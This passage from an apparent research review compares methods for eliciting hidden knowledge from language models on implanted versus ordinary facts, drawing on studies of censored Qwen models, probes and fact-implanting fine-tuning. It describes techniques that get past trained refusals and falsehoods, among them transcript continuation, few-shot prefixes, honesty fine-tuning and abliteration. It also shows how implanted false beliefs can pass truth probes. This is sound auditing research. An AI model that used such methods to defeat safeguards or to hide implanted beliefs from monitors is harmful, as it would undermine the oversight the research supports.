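|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation reader, with a reference model | 90% | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Activation reader, without a reference model | 45% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Questioning only | 40% | 40% | 35% | 5% |

The activation reader clearly works on the unmixed models, with or without a reference model. Without a reference model, it succeeded 4 times (10%) on the distilled models and raised 2 false alarms on models with no implanted fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

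The score fell from 90% to 15% when the builder changed the recipe but kept belief and behaviour the same, so the 90% doesn't estimate how much ordinary knowledge the reader would recover. The top row doesn't apply to anything learned in pretraining, because no reference model exists for it. The middle row is the relevant one for the reader, but its scores vary too much to give a single rate. Questioning gives steadier scores, and its 35% to 40% is a more plausible guide. But with 40 models per recipe, the table can't rule out a 20-point difference between recipes, and ordinary facts may differ from implanted ones in other ways.

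Whether the reader outperforms questioning depends on whether it has a reference model and on how the tested model was trained. With a reference, the reader scores 50 points higher than questioning on the unmixed models but 20 points lower on the distilled ones, a difference of about two standard errors. Without a reference, it scores 5 points higher on the unmixed models, which is half a standard error, and lower than questioning on the others. A provider checking customers' fine-tuned models should probably choose the reader with a reference. An auditor looking for something learned in pretraining should start with questioning.

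The reader nearly failed on distilled models, but it might still work on ordinary knowledge. Distillation can make a fact unusually hard to read, and ordinary facts might be more salient. A score near zero on the unmixed models would have been stronger evidence against the reader, if those models passed the damage checks. The builder could test the reader further by running it, without a reference, on independently verifiable facts that the models learned in ordinary training.

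## Testing elicitation on knowledge that nobody implanted

Researchers can test directly whether scores on implanted facts carry over to facts the model learned in ordinary training by running the same method on both and scoring it the same way. Suppose a method recovers 70% of the implanted facts and 30% of the ordinary ones. If the implanted facts are about cakes and the ordinary ones about obscure record labels, the gap could just reflect the difference in subject. The two groups of facts need to be alike in everything that affects the score, apart from how the model learned them.

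### What to match

Topic is the easiest thing to match. Both groups can contain the same kind of claim, such as who wrote a certain book, so that the answers are about equally long and equally hard to guess. Next is how often the model states each fact when asked, much as Szablewski's team matched quirk expression rates.

A model may recognise one fact that it never states and know nothing of another. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, but they could still recognise many of them. The researchers found the same order in the leading commercial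 models, which they asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could often judge answers that they couldn't produce. A fair comparison between facts should therefore match how well the model recognises them as well as how often it states them.

Test builders can also use this gap by stopping the fine-tuning while the model recognises the implanted fact but rarely states it. The fact is then hard to elicit, even though the model was not trained to conceal it.

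Davidson and colleagues also replaced facts they had already taught the models. The models then gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. An implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F may likewise coexist with 350°F, while most ordinary facts have no competing version. It's safer to implant facts about things that weren't in the model's earlier training data.

How well a model retrieves a fact can also depend on the kinds of request it has been trained to answer. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), every model was trained on the same plain statements about new capital cities. Models that had earlier been trained to answer certain kinds of request about other facts, even with wrong answers, were much better at retrieving the new capitals. Synthetic documents that include quizzes could therefore improve a model's answers about facts that nobody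 implanted. Testing implanted and non-implanted facts in the same fine-tuned model gives both the same benefit.

### Getting an answer key

For ordinary facts, researchers need separate evidence that the claim is true and that the model learned it.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A public database lists the fact | The claim is true | The model may never have learned it |
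| A similar model without censorship states it | The claim is probably true, and a model of this kind can learn it | The other model may be wrong or have read different text |
| The tested model states it in a few of many attempts | The model can produce it | It may be a lucky guess, and the best-hidden facts never appear |
| The tested model accepts the right answer and rejects wrong ones | The model recognises the fact | Poorly chosen wrong answers are easy to reject |
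| The fact occurs in published training text | The model has seen it | The model may not have learned it, and a search can miss other wordings |

Every row but the first depends on something the tester chooses. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London". As a safeguard, testers can include questions the model can't know the answers to, such as questions about events after its training. If a method "recovers" 10% of those answers, about 10% of its other successes may also be guesses.

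### Facts that censored models withhold

Several Chinese developers train their models to refuse questions or give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, so they evidently retain at least some of the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) built an elicitation benchmark from such models, mainly two from the Qwen3 family.

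1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, 960 in all.
2. Qwen3 32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers for accuracy. The team kept the 100 questions with the worst grades, 10 for tuning the methods and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions accurately, answered each one 20 times. Other models split the answers into single claims and checked them. A claim had to turn up at least three times in the 20 answers, and more than 1,500 facts qualified.
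4. With each method, the tested model gave ten answers per question. Gemini 3 Flash marked whether each answer mentioned a fact, left it out or contradicted it. A fact counts as recovered if more answers mention it than contradict it.

Three methods worked most reliably. One drops the chat format and has the model continue a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" has given the official line and an "Unbiased AI" is about to speak. Another puts 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. The third fine-tunes the model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. In the smaller Qwen3 model, this fine-tuning raised the share of recovered facts from 26% to 73%.

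The team tested three much larger models with the two methods that need no access to weights. The table shows the share of facts recovered. GPT-4.1 mini, the source of the answer key, scored 97.8%.

| Model | Plain questions | Continuing a transcript | 16 examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

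None of the methods gave the models any information about the sensitive facts, so the models must have known or guessed them. Some facts are hard to guess, such as that the Chinese manifesto Charter 08 took inspiration from Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. But a model that knew nothing about a clash between police and passengers in a Hong Kong metro station could still guess that videos of it spread on social media. Longer answers leave more room for such guesses, and continuing a transcript produced notably longer text than the other ways of starting the model's answer. The study doesn't report how many facts a model would get by guessing, so part of the transcript method's lead may come from length.

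The successful methods seem to work largely by weakening the censorship. Sixteen examples of random chat unrelated to honesty also helped, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. The choice of questions therefore affects which methods do best. GPT-4.1 gave refusals a middling grade and falsehoods a low one, so the 100 lowest-scoring questions were mostly ones the models had answered with falsehoods. The team expects that abliteration, which removes the direction in activation space associated with refusing, would easily have performed best if they had picked questions that the models always refuse.

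This benchmark is a good test of methods for getting a truthful answer to a known question, but a much weaker test of methods that have to find the subject first. The models learned the facts in pretraining, but later training taught them how to treat these particular subjects, which could have made the subjects more salient than ordinary pretrained knowledge. The study didn't measure this effect.

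### Facts that models encode but rarely state

A model can also fail to state a fact that nobody trained it to withhold. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take every pairing of a right answer with a plausible wrong answer to a question, and let S be any score computed from the model. Then

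K = (pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The name could mislead a model because BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers scored each answer by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to write it, "Volvo" scored higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scored higher than none, so K was 3/8. When they instead asked the model whether each answer was correct and used its probability of saying yes as the score, K rose to 5/8. A probe, which is a linear classifier applied to the model's activations, ranked all eight pairs correctly.

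The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The answers are hard to guess because there are so many possibilities, with billions of possible spouses compared with about 200 capital cities. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the right answer from the database if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one from the same model.

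For every model and every kind of question, the probe had a higher average K than any of the three scores based on the model's outputs. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

How much of this is hidden knowledge depends on whether the comparison is fair. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the other scores had no training. Under the researchers' definition, hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible score based on outputs, but they tried only three. A classifier trained on the output probabilities for the same 2,000 questions would be a stronger baseline. The probe may also have learned general signs of a plausible answer. Testing it on facts the model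 can't know would show how accurate it is using those signs alone.

Errors in the answer key are a smaller worry. A language model judged whether each answer was right, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. For the manufacturer questions, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. One mistake can change whether a model counts as ranking everything perfectly, but it barely changes K.

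For an auditor, the more important limit is that ranking answers is easier than finding them. The model's single most likely answer, built up token by token, was correct 21.2% of the time. Having the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy to only 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list raised it to 32.0%, but an auditor who could do that wouldn't need the probe. A method can detect an ordinary fact inside a model and still barely help to elicit it.

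### Do the same methods come out ahead?

The rankings of elicitation methods on implanted and ordinary facts agree only partly. Writing the start of the model's answer and having the model continue plain text were among the better methods for several kinds of implanted secret, and both also drew more true facts from censored models.

Having the model write the user's next message was among the best methods for two of the three kinds of secret that Cywiński and colleagues implanted, but in both Qwen3 models it produced less honest answers than plain questioning did. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. The larger one finished the user's question and then gave the censored answer. The method may have worked on the implanted secrets partly because of how they were implanted. A model trained to assume that its user is a woman will easily write a message from a woman, whereas a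 user asking about Tiananmen Square has no reason to recite the facts.

Sparse autoencoders, which had given useful hints on several implanted secrets, also did poorly. Casademunt and colleagues looked for features that revealed more about the sensitive facts than the text itself did, and found only a few. They had kept keywords about China out of the feature labels so that the tool couldn't be used to search for the subject directly. This was a small side investigation, and they don't rule out better results on other models.

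The salience of implanted facts might explain both failures, but so might the tests' differences in base model, kind of concealment and definition of success.

Even two tests on ordinary knowledge can rank the same methods differently. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, a probe always did better than asking the model whether an answer was correct. In the censored Qwen3 32B, asking did better. The model was shown its own answers as if another model had written them, and it told truthful answers from untruthful ones with 86.3% accuracy (averaged over the two kinds), against 71.3% for a probe. The two methods were about equal in the smaller model. The most likely reason for the different rankings is that Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on the same four kinds of question as the test, while the Qwen probe was trained on 306 pairs of general statements. So a change in ranking between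 implanted and ordinary facts is informative only if each method was set up the same way for both.

### Can a probe tell implanted facts from genuine ones?

Slocum and colleagues used probes to compare the two kinds of fact directly. Their standard truth probe is a logistic regression on one middle-layer activation of Llama 3.3 70B, taken at the last token of a statement. They trained it on 200 true and false statements about everyday categories, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They gave it pairs of statements about each implanted subject, one stating the implanted claim and one stating the real fact. An implanted fact passed on a pair if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

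Facts implanted with synthetic documents mostly passed this test, except for the most absurd ones. Facts that the researchers had only put in the prompt also passed, even though models readily abandon those under pressure. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a fact resembles genuine knowledge.

In a harder test, the team implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 subjects that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, counting the implanted false claims as false, and tested it on the remaining one. They implanted true facts as well so that the probe wouldn't just learn to detect synthetic training.

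This probe identified most of the implanted false facts as false. It failed on the most plausible ones, missing all of those about events after the model's original training, such as a crushed uprising against the Assad government in Syria, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, it identified more of the false facts about the earlier events, so the synthetic documents had themselves left a detectable trace.

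The probe may flag facts that the model believes. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into labelled features. Some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and conventional. The probe may have detected the synthetic documents' tone of surprise.

### Why a salient fact can pass a truth probe

A truth probe reads the model's activation while the model is processing the claim, so it never sees the unrelated text on which salience shows. It computes a score

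s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is the activation after statement x, and w and b come from training. If narrow fine-tuning adds a constant push v to every activation, every score changes by the same amount, w · v. The gap between "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes bake at 350°F" stays the same, and if the push is at right angles to w, neither score changes at all.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, one for truth and one for baking, and the probe uses only the first. In a model with an ordinary belief about cakes, the 450°F statement might give (1, 4) and a sentence from a cover letter (0, 0). If the model also had a push towards baking, they might give (1, 5) and (0, 1). The probe scores the cake statement at 1 in both cases. The push is obvious only in the cover letter, where baking shouldn't be active.

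The harder probe could use any direction, but it couldn't have used a constant push either. All 60 subjects went through the same model, so a constant push would have appeared in every activation, whether the statement was true or false and whether or not anyone had implanted the subject. The researchers trained this model on 40,000 documents per fact without mixing in any web text, so it may well have carried strong traces of its training, yet its most plausible facts still passed for genuine.

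### A comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have run one elicitation method on both implanted and ordinary facts and also measured the salience of those facts. Slocum and colleagues come closest on internal measurements, but they measured salience in a Qwen model much smaller than the models they probed. Davidson and colleagues asked similar questions about implanted and real facts, but in different models and without examining activations.

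A small version of the experiment could use one open model with a billion or two weights and one kind of fact, such as who wrote a given book:

1. Ask the model for the authors of several thousand real books, many times each. Keep 100 that it names correctly in, say, 1% to 10% of attempts and recognises reliably. These are the ordinary facts.
2. Choose 100 other real books whose authors the model neither names nor recognises, and implant those facts with synthetic documents. Because the facts are true and new to the model, they have no rival answers.
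3. Train one version on the documents alone and another with ten times as much unrelated text. Stop each when the model names and recognises the implanted authors about as often as the ordinary ones.
4. Measure salience in the same way for every fact. On unrelated web text, record how highly the logit lens ranks each author's name, compared with equally common names that belong to none of the authors. This needs no reference model, so it works for facts from pretraining.
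5. Ask the model to describe each book without naming the author, and count a success if the name is among the logit lens's five strongest guesses. Test the ordinary facts in the original model too, in case fine-tuning on books has changed them.

A simple regression can then separate the effect of salience from that of implanting:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β · implanted + γ · salience

Here p is the chance of recovering a fact, and "implanted" is 1 for implanted facts and 0 for ordinary ones. If β is close to zero and γ isn't, salience accounts for the difference in recovery between the two kinds.

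Suppose the method recovers 70% of the facts in the unmixed version, 45% in the mixed version and 40% of the ordinary facts. With 100 facts in each group, the standard error of a difference is about 7 percentage points, so the unmixed score is clearly too high to represent ordinary facts, while the mixed score is a reasonable guide. If the mixed version scored 65% even though its facts were no more salient than the ordinary ones, something other than salience would be making implanted facts easier to recover. Because facts in the same model share a training run, each version needs to be trained several times, perhaps five. At the earlier estimate of 9 minutes for 20 million tokens in a model of this size, the ten runs would take about a day at most, even with the added text.

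Adding a second method, such as starting the answer with "The author is", would also test whether the ranking carries over. To test methods that break concealment, the builder could train the model to withhold half of the facts in each group, using the same kind of refusal for both groups.

The books the model doesn't know would probably still be more obscure than those it half knows, and obscurity might affect the score. To remove this difference, researchers could pretrain a small model and randomly choose which invented facts to scatter through the pretraining text and which to implant afterwards. Gu's team has already scattered invented biographies through web text, so only the later implanting and the elicitation test would be new.
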